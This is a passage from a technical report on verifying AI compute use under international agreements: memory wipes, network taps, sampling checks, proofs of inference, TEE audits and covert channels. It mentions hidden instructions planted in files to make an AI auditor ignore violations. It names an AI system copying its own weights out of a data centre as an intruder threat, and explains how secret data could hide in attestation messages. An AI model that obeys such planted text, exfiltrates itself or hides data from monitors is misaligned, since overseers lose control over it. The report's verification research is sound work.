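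A verifier can also test what a machine is storing. In a memory challenge, the verifier's device requests the contents of a randomly chosen location and allows too little time for the machine to fetch them from elsewhere. This can confirm that an approved model is in memory. It can also prove that nothing else is there, if the machine must first fill its entire memory with values the verifier chose.

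Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of this second use:

1. The verifier sends a short seed.
2. The machine hashes the seed into a very long series of values, each depending on earlier ones, and overwrites its memory with them.
3. The verifier requests values from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each.
4. A machine that stored the value can read it in roughly 100 nanoseconds. A machine that discarded it, to make room for something else, has to recompute it.

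In Amodo Design's test, the CPU could calculate 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, but recomputing any of the requested values required at least 65,536 hashes, so a cheater would miss the deadline.

The calculation is slow because the machine must produce far more values than it keeps. In one configuration, filling 130 gibibytes of memory would have taken 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller sections, each with its own series of values, made this much faster. Amodo Design estimates, from speeds measured on H200 equipment, that wiping a tray (one of the computers in a rack) of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes without the disks and could take more than 24 hours with them. The test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged 160 mebibytes a second over a whole terabyte, and the GB200 system has 15 terabytes.

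A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of an operator's computing time. If the disks made each wipe take 24 hours, even a weekly wipe would take up 14%. Amodo Design is therefore considering data centres with storage separate from the trays.

Every connected machine needs wiping at the same time, or the operator could move secret data to one that isn't being wiped. The operating system also needs some memory for itself, which Amodo Design expects to keep under a gibibyte. That is too small for a large model, but a thousand machines with nearly a gibibyte each could together hold most of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter.

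Wiping is most useful when combined with taps. It removes half-trained models and hidden programs, and anything the operator loads afterwards has to cross a recorded link. It could also help with Kimpson's silent failure, because a verifier could make the reference recording right after a wipe, when the machine holds only approved software.

### Chips and taps as recorders

| | Recorder in the chip | Network tap |
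|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 3.7 to 7.9 years for new accelerators to displace old ones | Months for links leaving the site, years for those between accelerators |
| Trust | Both sides must trust the same processor and enclosure | Each side can rely on its own processors, but both must inspect the splitters and watch the cables |
| Detail | Operations and memory contents, even inside a copper rack | Exact inputs and outputs, but not how the accelerators produced them |
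| Coverage | Every chip with a working recorder | Every machine behind the tap, whoever made it, provided that no other link exists |

North-south taps are the better starting point for an agreement in the next few years. The parts are already on sale, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Recording outside the chip makes the site's physical boundary critical. If someone runs a secret cable out of the building, a tap will miss the traffic on it, while a recorder on the chip will keep working. Still, guarding the edge of one site is a more familiar task than protecting 200,000 separate chips from their owner.

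A tap also can't measure spare capacity, because it can't count the operations the accelerators performed. Power sensors are the most practical substitute until chips have trustworthy meters, but neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp have shown that their methods work across a real fleet.

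## Checking that a record matches the computation

A log can keep a false record intact. If doctored software records a minute of forbidden training as customer service by approved model 7, the signature is still valid, the counter has no gap and every inclusion proof succeeds. Cankaya and colleagues treat even a network tap's recordings as raw evidence that still needs checking for correctness and compliance.

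*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a scheme for auditing AI work on someone else's machines. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the stored data, but not that the machine ran the calculation as claimed. Checking that requires redoing the calculation or obtaining a proof of it. Redoing the calculations behind all 288 million of the example fleet's daily records would take a second fleet, so the verifier picks records at random and challenges the operator to justify them.

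### How many records to check

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is sound with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The verifier therefore finds at least one false record with probability

P(detect) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of records are false, the chance that 300 checks all miss them is (0.99)³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the chance of detection is about 95%. A verifier who makes 300 checks and finds nothing wrong can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the records are false, because the checks would probably have exposed a larger share. This doesn't mean that the operator is 95% likely to be honest.

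The formula does not depend on the size of the log, so the verifier learns as much from 300 checks on 288 million records as from 300 checks on 288,000. Similarly, a pollster needs roughly the same number of interviews in a large country as in a small one. But in a large fleet, even 1% of the computing power is a large amount.

| Checks, all clean | Highest share of false records | Equivalent in accelerators | Time those need for 10²⁵ FLOP |
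|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19,000 | 15 days |
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 | 145 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 | 4 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 | 40 years |

At 300 checks a day, the verifier reaches the last row in 100 days.

The verifier can also decide how often to check records based on the violation it most wants to catch. At 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations a record, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes up about 417 million records, however the operator spreads them over chips and months. To have a 95% chance of checking at least one of them, the verifier needs to make enough random checks to include three on average. Two checks a day would be enough by the time the run finished, and 288 a day would be enough before it was 1% complete.

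Random checks are very unlikely to catch a small violation. If a single forbidden conversation occupies one record, 300 checks that day have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

The formula also assumes that the operator commits to its records before anyone chooses which to check, and that it cannot predict the choice. The two sides could each commit to a random number, reveal both, and use the combination to pick the records. This would also stop the verifier from steering challenges towards records useful for spying. Finally, the formula assumes that the records come from all over the log, because checking 300 minutes from one rack provides little evidence about the other racks.

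Each check must also detect a false record when it samples one. If replay catches only half of false records, 300 clean checks put the upper limit on the share that could be false at 2% instead of 1%. Missing data must count as a failed check, or a cheating operator would discard the data behind its false records. The log must also be complete, because sampling can't catch computation that was never recorded.

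### Replay and rounding

The most direct check is replay, in which a separate machine runs the recorded job again and compares the hash of its output with the hash in the record.

The same model can give different outputs for identical inputs because computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

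Accelerators split long sums among thousands of circuits, and the order of addition can depend on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. The resulting numerical differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two words with almost equal scores the model chooses, and everything after that word may then differ too. A user who asks the same question at noon and at midnight may therefore get different answers only because the server was busier at noon. Another cause, according to FAR.AI's report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), is expert routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts.

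*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that if verifiers accept approximate matches, an operator could alter its software to hide extra computation and pass off the discrepancies as rounding errors. Statistical tests limit how much an operator can hide this way, but can't reduce it to zero.

Another solution is software that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab published such software in 2025, and *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* puts the loss of throughput at about 20%, equal to the work of 40,000 accelerators in the example fleet. The loss in production can be much smaller. Thinking Machines reports 5% for its own training runs, and DeepSeek reports minimal overhead.

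*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* instead proposes leaving the production software unchanged and logging whatever affects its rounding. Cankaya also wants provers to keep such a log. This approach seems better because it doesn't slow the fleet, and the extra work is limited to the few records that the verifier checks.

The replay machine must still imitate the original chip exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial scheme in which operators put up deposits and verifiers rerun disputed requests. The scheme meets this requirement by restricting each operator to a single GPU architecture. A rival state may not have the prover's chips, or may not trust them. If its own hardware took ten times as long to imitate them, 288 daily checks of one accelerator-minute each would keep two accelerators busy all day.

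That assumes the verifier can rerun one accelerator's share of a model separately from the rest. The scheme in *Trusting What You Cannot See* makes this possible by dividing the model into blocks of layers and committing to the values that pass between them. The verifier can then rerun one block, or one block at one step of training, without repeating everything before it.

### Whose machine runs the replay

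If the verifier owns the replay machine, it knows which program the machine ran and can compare the weights and code with an approved list. Without a list, someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar program is training a model. No procedure can do that for every program, so an agreement would have to restrict operators to a simpler programming language or accept some false alarms.

The prover has reason to object, because a rival's machine would handle its weights, code and customers' conversations. Keeping the machine in a sealed room at the prover's facility reduces the risk of a leak, but even a small leak could reveal a training technique, which takes much less data to describe than a set of weights.

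If the replay machine belongs to the prover, the secrets stay with the prover, but the verifier sees only that the hashes of the inputs and outputs match the log. A dishonest prover could therefore rerun a forbidden training program on that machine, reproduce the original result bit for bit, and pass the check.

Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a way round this called compartmentalisation, which limits the size of each piece of work so that training can't fit, whatever the program. For inference, it would work like this:

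1. The operator freezes a copy of its weights and inference code and commits to it.
2. It divides the recorded traffic into pairs of an input and an output, such as the prompts and replies of one conversation.
3. The verifier picks pairs at random.
4. The replay machine starts from the frozen copy, receives only the chosen input and has to reproduce the output. The input, the output and the amount of computation must all stay below agreed limits.

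A conversation fits easily, since even a million tokens of input take up only about 2 megabytes. But to reproduce the weights from a training run on a trillion tokens, the machine would need about a million times as much input and computation. Developers use 30 to 100 times as many tokens as that to train a modern model from scratch.

An operator might try to declare each training step as a separate pair. But each step starts from the weights and running averages left by the previous one, which the frozen copy doesn't contain, so the operator would have to supply them as input. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, these total roughly 10–20 terabytes, millions of times more data than the million-token conversation.

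Compression could narrow that gap but probably not close it. Some fine-tuning would still fit, because an adapter (a small set of extra weights) with a million 16-bit values takes up only 2 megabytes. The operator will also want to replace the frozen copy when it releases a better model, so the parties would have to agree on how often it may do this and check the new weights separately.

Compartmentalisation would add a good deal to the limits on wiring that Scher and Thiergart favour. If each rack were capped at 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of a trillion-parameter model would take more than a day. But researchers trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B by sending heavily compressed updates only once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-parameter model, the cap would slow training only about tenfold.

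A tenfold slowdown is too little if hidden chips are scarce. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, suggests that states might, on an optimistic estimate, keep the unmonitored share of the world's computing power down to 0.1%. A cheater could then train faster on monitored chips than on hidden ones unless safeguards slowed training on the monitored chips about a thousandfold.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

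A zero-knowledge proof could show that an approved model produced an output, without the verifier seeing the weights or having to trust the prover's machine. In one common kind, the prover writes the calculation as a long table in which each row must follow from earlier rows by fixed rules. The prover extends the table with an error-correcting code, so that one wrong number changes a large part of the result, and commits to the extended table with a Merkle tree. A hash of the commitment determines a few places that the prover must reveal. A false table would almost certainly break the rules at one of these places, and added random values prevent the revealed places from exposing the weights.

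For years, producing such proofs was far too slow for large models. In 2024, zkLLM needed 803 GPU-seconds, or more than 13 minutes on one GPU, to produce one proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues describe existing systems as either unable to handle language models or seriously inefficient.

The computation needed to prove inference fell sharply in November 2026, when Anthropic released FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for users to confirm which model answered them, and as a possible tool for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Each token passes through only about 17 billion of these, and the computation needed for a proof depends on the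 smaller number.

On a single H100, FlashProve proves 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. The following figures come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, once for each model. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

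FlashProve is still a prototype. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, while real conversations can run to hundreds of thousands (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Because Anthropic's AI model Claude helped build it, the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, and the program that produces FlashProve's proofs has no formal checks. A bug in that program couldn't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it might cause a proof to leak information about the weights.

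Proving everything would take 94 times the normal computation and require 94 extra fleets. Random checks make the overhead manageable. If the verifier demands proofs for 288 of the example fleet's records a day, the work would take about 27,000 accelerator-minutes, which would keep 19 of the 200,000 accelerators busy. The verifier could reduce this further by asking for proof of only one request from each of those records. The 288 daily proofs would then total about 5.4 gigabytes and take one H100 45 minutes to produce.

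Even a million-fold overhead for proofs might be tolerable. An operator that set aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs could still prove one token in a billion. On average, a cheating operator would get about a billion false tokens, or a few gigabytes of text, past the verifier before the verifier challenged one.

Long conversations complicate this calculation because a model's next token depends on everything before it. Proving one token after 10,000 tokens of context would seem to require proving all 10,000 steps, which would make the overhead for a single sampled token 10,000 times higher.

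The operator can avoid this by committing to the keys and values that the model stores for each earlier token. The verifier then challenges a single step, asking the operator to prove that the model, given these stored values and this token, produced that next token and those new keys and values. The proof covers only that step, because the earlier steps could also have been challenged.

With this answer, each step produces about 30 kilobytes of keys and values for a model such as Kimi K3, instead of a few bytes of text, and a cheat could hide information in all of it. The objection is therefore serious at a million-fold proving overhead, where a billion false steps could carry 30 terabytes, enough for many copies of a trillion-parameter model. It would be much weaker if a future system could prove single steps at FlashProve's roughly hundredfold overhead. The same 0.1% would then cover one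 proof in every 94,000 steps, and the false steps could carry only about 3 gigabytes.

Proof systems are also starting to accept longer inputs. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that in August 2026 the start-up Attestable announced a system with a limit of 16,000 tokens, though the company describes its benchmarks as alpha results.

Some methods take even less computation but give weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses the observation that two models with sufficiently different outputs also have different activations. Checking those activations takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the security depends on a statistical regularity. Attestation from a trusted execution environment would also take less computation than a full proof, but stolen keys would again be a problem. *Beyond Training* (2026) found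 that none of four AI providers offered customers attested inference through their APIs, and judged that the providers could meet a legal requirement for it within two or three years.

### Inference only, or training too

Researchers disagree about whether to verify only inference at first or to work on training as well. In support of starting with inference, *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proof of which model is running as technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Developers want this proof for their own protection, since it would reveal an insider who had tampered with a deployed model.

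Inference checks might also be enough to verify a ban on large training runs. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work points out that under such a ban, somebody will claim that their chips run only inference, and other states will need to test that claim. A verifier who can account for nearly all of a fleet's capacity as real inference doesn't need to understand anyone's training methods. Until training checks are ready, auditors could examine new models after training.

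The main counterargument is that inference has become part of training. Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that developers may use growing amounts of inference in their own training programmes, not just to serve customers. In reinforcement learning, a monitored fleet of chips could generate the model's attempts at tasks while a hidden site a thousandth of its size updated the weights, and every inference record would still be accurate. Freezing the fleet's weights would hamper this, because the fleet couldn't load the improved model for the next round, but it wouldn't stop a hidden site from training a different model on the fleet's answers.

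Enforcing an agreement that allows training below some limit requires verifying the training itself. *Towards Verifiable AI* observes that training can tolerate slower proofs because it happens less often than inference. But a frontier run costs so much that even doubling the cost would be unacceptable, and earlier proof systems for training could handle only light fine-tuning. Replaying a random sample of training steps is closer to practical use, especially because some developers already train with deterministic software.

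Checking inference first makes sense if the first agreement is a pause on large training runs. If states instead agree to cap training or restrict the data used for it, inference checks would not test whether they are keeping their main commitment.

### When a check fails

A failed check shows that two hashes don't match, but not whether a hardware fault, a software bug or a lie caused the difference.

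The more often honest checks fail, the more cheating can go unnoticed. Suppose one honest check in 10,000 fails. With 288 checks a day, the verifier would see an innocent mismatch about every five weeks. An operator who falsified 0.01% of its records, covering the work of only 20 accelerators, would cause mismatches at the same rate. If one honest check in 100 failed, falsifying the records of 2,000 accelerators would cause no more mismatches than innocent faults do. The parties therefore need to test the system thoroughly before the agreement starts, to learn which faults are normal and how common they are.

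They also need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, with each stage requiring more disclosure than the last. One possible sequence is:

1. Both sides run the record again on several machines. If the mismatch disappears, the first replay was probably at fault.
2. If the operator committed to intermediate values, investigators compare the original with the replay halfway through, then halfway through whichever part contains the first difference, and so on. In a calculation of a million steps, 20 comparisons find the step where the two diverge.
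3. They run a known job on the original accelerator, since a damaged circuit will often repeat its error. The operator has to keep the chip for this.
4. The verifier checks more records from the same chip, job and period. Innocent faults should stay close to their normal rate, while a hidden training run would produce many more mismatches.
5. If the cause is still unclear, the operator discloses more data or admits inspectors, on terms that the parties have already settled.

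The second stage helps when the two states' replay machines disagree. Cryptographers have studied a similar case, in which two computers give different answers and at least one is assumed to be correct. Each state can accept that assumption without trusting its rival, because it can trust its own machine. The dispute can then be narrowed to one small calculation that both states can examine.

The investigation of a mismatch must have a deadline and end in a finding of either technical error or deliberate violation, or a cheating operator could keep every case open. Where a single case remains unclear, the parties could agree on a yearly threshold for mismatches. If one check in 10,000 fails innocently, an honest operator facing 288 checks a day would average 10.5 mismatches a year and have about a 0.6% chance of reaching 20. An operator who also falsified 0.01% of its records would reach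 20 in more than half of years.

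## What the log reveals to the people who read it

An operator that follows every rule may still reveal secrets through its compute log, because other people read the log. Signatures and random checks protect the verifier from false records, but they don't keep the operator's information confidential.

### Whose secrets are at stake

Running a model for customers usually involves three parties, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out what each wants. The model's owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the other two. The customer wants to hide prompts and replies. The company that runs the machines wants to assure both that it can't see what they want hidden. A compute log adds a fourth party, the verifier, which may be a rival's government.

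Developers have other secrets too, such as how they train, how much compute a run takes and when the next model is due.

States worry that logs could reveal military use. Petrie and colleagues warn that the transparency current verification methods require could compromise national security and speed up an AI race by passing technology to competitors. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons, and logging in military data centres would probably meet similar resistance.

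Citizens' conversations also pass through the monitored machines. The reader they have most reason to fear may be their own government.

### Guessing what a hash hides

A reader can find the value behind an unsalted hash by guessing, as with the two election candidates. Even a large number of possible values gives little protection. The CPU in Amodo Design's memory-wiping test could hash a million customer numbers in about 25 milliseconds and all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in about four minutes.

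*No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes companies that relied on hashing to make data anonymous. The FTC accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of sending Facebook the hashed email addresses of people seeking help, knowing that Facebook would recover the addresses. A company can also track someone by a hash that nobody reverses, because the same input always gives the same hash. In an earlier case, the FTC alleged that a company called Nomi had tracked shoppers by hashes of the number that identifies a device on a network.

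The hashes of inputs and outputs need the most care in a compute log. At the DeepSeek rates used earlier, a busy accelerator produces about 90,000 tokens a minute, and nobody could guess them all. But in a quiet minute, the record might cover only a one-word reply, which a reader might be able to guess and check against the hash.

The salts in the sample record prevent this guessing. If each has 128 random bits, a reader has to try about 3 × 10³⁸ salts for each possible reply. Each record needs a fresh salt, because if every record shared one, identical messages would still give identical hashes, and anyone who learned the salt from one opened record could start guessing the messages behind the others.

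*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) points out a drawback of salts in a proposed signed receipt that covers one AI request. A customer who kept the request can hash it again to confirm that the receipt matches, but if the hash is salted, someone must also supply the salt. This is less of a problem in a compute log, because the prover has to produce the salt along with the data whenever the verifier issues a challenge.

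The sample record leaves two sensitive fields unsalted: the fingerprint of activations and the hash of the weights. A reader with a copy of the model could run it on a guessed conversation and check whether it produces the same four numbers as the fingerprint. The hash of the weights is unsalted so that anyone can compare it with the approved list, but this also lets a reader count how many accelerators run each model every minute. For a commercial model, that count is close to a sales figure. Salting both fields would hide this information, but the verifier would then have to issue a challenge to find out which model ran.

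### What times and totals reveal

Suppose a verifier can read the time, class and operations fields in the example fleet's records. The records show 100,000 accelerators training at their usual speed throughout November, then all switching to inference on 1 December. The verifier can add up the operations and conclude that somebody has just finished a training run of about 10²⁶ FLOP. A competitor with this information could guess that a new model was coming and bring forward its own release.

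Inference records also reveal demand, because the number of operations rises and falls with it. A reader could see whether a new product had succeeded or a large customer had left. At a defense site, a surge in the middle of the night might reveal a military operation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that someone who knows when certain requests were sent can match them with the traffic on a machine and identify users.

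More detailed measurements are more likely to leak secrets. The CounterSEVeillance attack recovered secrets from a trusted execution environment (TEE) by reading the processor's performance counters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe accelerators that switch off such measurements during confidential work, but compute accounting depends on them. Signing one total per minute, without exposing the counter itself, would probably protect secrets and still allow accounting, because the attack relies on much finer readings.

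Telemetry can also reveal information that the verifier has no right to know. Cankaya describes an AI inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li, that distinguished training from inference using readings such as power, memory use and temperature. It also classified the model's size, which a developer may regard as a trade secret.

Tsyrulnikov suggests several ways to make receipts harder to link, including changing the signing key regularly and leaving out meaningful sequence numbers. A compute log can't easily do either, because it needs registered keys to limit the damage from a stolen key and counters to expose missing records.

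A better solution for a treaty is to keep the records at the site and send the rival state only a Merkle root each minute. If every accelerator has a fixed place in the tree, the root is 32 bytes long whether the fleet is idle or training. A tap that sends out one hash per megabyte would emit about 75,000 hashes a second at the example fleet's full load and fewer when demand fell. But with only the roots, the verifier can't add up operations or notice a gap without requesting more data.

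The prover could publish labels for ranges of hashes. In Cankaya's example, one range covers a reply to a prompt and another covers a file download. Labels help the verifier challenge complete objects instead of arbitrary slices of traffic, but they also disclose the mix of work at the site.

### Aggregate claims

The least an operator can disclose is one agreed fact about many records, such as "this model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP". FlexHEG's guarantee processors or a zero-knowledge proof could support such a claim without revealing the exact amount.

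A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but a verifier that can choose the limit can keep asking. It can next ask whether the total was below 5 × 10²⁵, and each further answer halves the remaining range. Ten answers narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width, so an agreement should fix the limits in advance.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies a similar restriction to broader questions. An AI auditor reads private files inside a TEE and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most 2 bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits a session. Stealing a terabyte of weights at that rate would take 100 billion sessions, but a 256-bit key could leak in four, so the parties would also need to limit the total leak across all sessions.

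Simple totals, such as a count of operations, reveal little, but for many rules they can't show whether a developer has complied. One of Cankaya's examples is a rule that AI models must keep their written reasoning in a form people can understand.

### Opening records later, or only a few

Some secrets become less sensitive with time. A developer may not mind disclosing the size of a training run once the model is on sale, so an operator could commit to its records now and reveal them later.

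The idea of committing to records and revealing them in stages comes from nuclear arms control. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018) proposes that North Korea commit to a complete list of its nuclear weapons sites, using a Merkle tree with a place for each site. North Korea could reveal a site's location first and withhold further data, such as the number of warheads and the amount of plutonium, until shortly before an inspection. It might prefer to begin with sites that other states already knew about, but those states would gain more confidence if they could choose the sites at random.

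*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) extends the method by linking the commitments for each warhead over time. It also combines hash functions from the American SHA and Russian GOST families, so neither country has to rely only on the other's standard.

A compute log could use the same layers if each field had its own salt. An operator could then reveal the number of operations in a record without exposing the hash of the training data. Delaying disclosure is less useful for weights and military work, which may stay sensitive for years. The delay also gives a cheater time to benefit from a violation before anyone can discover it.

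Opening a random sample limits how much the verifier sees, but even a tiny sample contains a lot of text. If all 288 of the example fleet's daily checks fell on busy inference records, they would cover about 26 million tokens of output, most of it written for customers. No company could hand that text to a rival state, so a machine has to read the opened records and report only the result.

### An agreed audit program in a TEE

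A TEE can run a program that both sides have approved, on data that neither shows the other. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that tests the safety of AI models this way:

1. The TEE starts from published software and creates an encryption key. It attests to both, so the parties can confirm what they are connected to.
2. The model's owner sends the weights in encrypted form. The auditor does the same with the test questions and the code that marks the answers.
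3. The TEE runs the test and releases a single score, with an attestation that includes hashes of the model and the test.
4. The score and attestation go into a public log.
5. When someone later uses the model in a TEE, another attestation ties the reply to the model that earned the score.

The auditor tests the model without ever seeing its weights, and the owner can't train the model to pass because it never sees the questions. For a compute log, the auditor's program could instead check opened records and return a pass or a fail.

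Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's cloud, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's TEE ran only on CPUs, which made the test very slow.

| | CPU with TEE | CPU without TEE | GPU without TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a test of general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

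The TEE itself slowed the work by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining gap comes from using CPUs. The GPU also ran the uncompressed model, which helps explain its higher accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on GPUs with built-in TEEs could reduce the overhead to about five times. Even the prototype's cost would be tolerable for a small random sample of records.

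Trust is a harder problem, because everyone must rely on the TEE's manufacturer, and the operator might extract the TEE's attestation key. Running the same audit on several makers' TEEs would let the verifier believe whichever it trusted most, but it would also increase the prover's risk, since a flaw in any one of them could expose the data.

Rowstron concedes that an operator could also hide instructions in its files telling an AI auditor to ignore violations, and that nothing can reliably stop the auditor from reading them. Rowstron's defence is a signed transcript that records exactly which files the auditor read. However, the operator holds the key to the detailed report, so a rival state could examine the evidence only if the operator cooperated.

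### Cankaya's audit environment

Cankaya's alternative is a small, airgapped set of machines inside the prover's data centre, and it doesn't require both states to trust the same chip. The prover and the verifier would each supply a cluster, and a third party would supply another, with different hardware, software and suppliers.

Each cluster has two parts. Replaying AI work requires a fast accelerator, which is too complex for anyone to secure fully. A simple controller, built from circuits that its owner can check thoroughly, therefore directs the accelerator and makes the important comparisons. Checking one record would work like this:

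1. The verifier sends a challenge naming a hash. It travels over a one-way optical link, and the prover watches for any signal going back.
2. The prover supplies the data behind the hash, along with the settings needed to repeat the work. Optical splitters deliver identical copies to all three clusters.
3. Each controller hashes the data and compares the result with the prover's original commitment.
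4. The controller gives its accelerator the model and the recorded input, but not the recorded output. A sabotaged accelerator therefore can't simply repeat the answer that the prover wants.
5. The accelerator runs the model and returns its output, which the controller compares with the record.
6. Agreed software checks whether the work followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on the approved list.
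7. The three clusters compare verdicts. If they all agree, the result leaves through equipment that the prover controls. This equipment converts the light signal to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself, and sends the result at a fixed or random time. The verifier's machine receives a copy, so it can confirm that the prover didn't change the message.

If the record passes, the message needs to contain only the hash the verifier asked about. If it fails, the message could add the hashes of the suspicious data. The verifier learns which records to investigate, but not what they contain.

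Nobody has built the whole environment, but parts of it have precedents. CIVET, a system for arms control, analyses radiation readings from nuclear warheads and shows inspectors only a "go" or "no-go" result. For the TrustGuard project, researchers built a prototype device that repeats a processor's calculations before releasing the output. Its design took only 3,543 lines of code, which suggests a controller could be small enough to check thoroughly.

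The environment can still leak information if the verifier's machine is rigged to give wrong verdicts. A single wrong verdict blocks the result, and the verifier can learn something from its absence. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and wants the parties to agree on a maximum number of faults. But which checks fail can convey more. With ten faults among a year's 105,120 checks, the pattern could encode about 145 bits. Releasing one combined verdict a day would reduce this to about 63 bits.

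That is far too little to steal weights, but Cankaya thinks even a few bits could matter in a room where a rival's machines handle weights and customers' data. Nobody can guarantee that a computer system has no faults, so the parties would have to accept some leakage. The environment might occupy only three server racks, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre. Cankaya leaves open how to power it securely.

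### The risk of surveillance

Cankaya wants the audit environment to run any program the parties choose, even on old records, so that cheaters can't predict what future software will detect. Some of these programs would be AI systems that read conversations and judge what the users were trying to do. With different instructions, the same equipment could search a year of conversations for political dissent.

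Gloria Z regards the erosion of privacy as one of the worst ways AI governance could fail, but argues that privacy and verification needn't conflict. Inside a TEE, an operator could run a fixed process that filters every prompt for misuse and passes anything suspicious to a second private system. An auditor would check the attestation without seeing any prompts. Users could prove they were old enough for a service without giving their names, and outsiders could use attestation to check that a government wasn't using AI for surveillance. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use TEEs to offer AI services designed so that the company can't read users' data, so there is commercial demand for much of the technology.

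The argument is convincing if the program is published and doesn't change. But attestation shows only which program ran, and a filter that flags dissent can produce as valid an attestation as one that flags bioweapons. The protection therefore depends on who approves the programs.

In Cankaya's design, the controllers could reject any code that the prover and verifier had not both signed. This gives each state a veto, which should protect its weights and military secrets. The veto protects citizens less, because two governments might agree to search for "covert influence campaigns", one of the forbidden uses Cankaya lists, and define the term to include their critics. Under a domestic law, one government might control both signatures. Publishing every audit program in a witnessed log would at least let the public see what the audits searched for.

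The stored text may be a greater danger than the audit environment. The verifier receives only hashes, but the operator must keep the original conversations for as long as the verifier can issue challenges. The example fleet would accumulate about 38 petabytes of output tokens a year, including conversations that the operator might otherwise delete. A government with power over the operator could demand this archive without needing access to the audit environment.

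The operator could greatly reduce this risk by deleting the text and the salts after, say, 30 days. Nobody could then recover the conversations from the hashes held abroad. Random checks would be almost as effective, because the verifier could complete nearly all of them within the month, and the operator could keep the few records still under investigation. However, the verifier could not go back to old records with better software.

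That loss seems acceptable for an agreement that limits training or allows only approved models, because the verifier can check those rules soon after the work is done. Rules about what people may use a model for are harder to reconcile with privacy, because a program has to read their conversations, and enforcement works better when the text is kept longer.

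## How attestation messages could carry secret data

The agreement requires an airgapped data centre to keep an outgoing link open so that it can send attestations to a verifier. These messages consist mostly of hashes and signatures, which look like random numbers to anyone without the keys and data behind them. Encrypted secrets look random too, so a guard watching the link can't tell by looking at a signature whether it also carries part of a stolen file.

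### Three possible senders

Whoever builds a recorder could design it to leak the prover's data. The verifier's network taps read everything that crosses a link and send reports to the verifier, so a rigged tap could hide data in its reports. A chip maker could rig an accelerator's attestation circuit in the same way, and would receive the hidden data directly if operators checked their chips through the company's server. The prover has to prevent such leaks, but it can't hold the recorder's signing key, because it could then forge records.

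The prover may also want to smuggle data out itself. Suppose an operator runs a forbidden experiment on monitored chips and needs to get the results off the site to use them elsewhere. An unexplained file sent over a recorded link would be exposed, but results hidden in an attestation would attract no attention. The operator receives a copy of every message to the verifier, so its staff outside the site could extract the results from that copy. In this case, the verifier has to prevent the leak.

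An intruder might be a hacker, a disloyal employee or an AI system that tries to copy its own weights out of the building. Both states would want to stop this. The intruder needs some influence over the messages and an accomplice who can see them. Publishing every root ensures that all readers see the same log, but it also gives the accomplice easy access to the roots. States that worry most about intruders may prefer to show the roots only to a few witnesses.

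### Simmons and the missile silos

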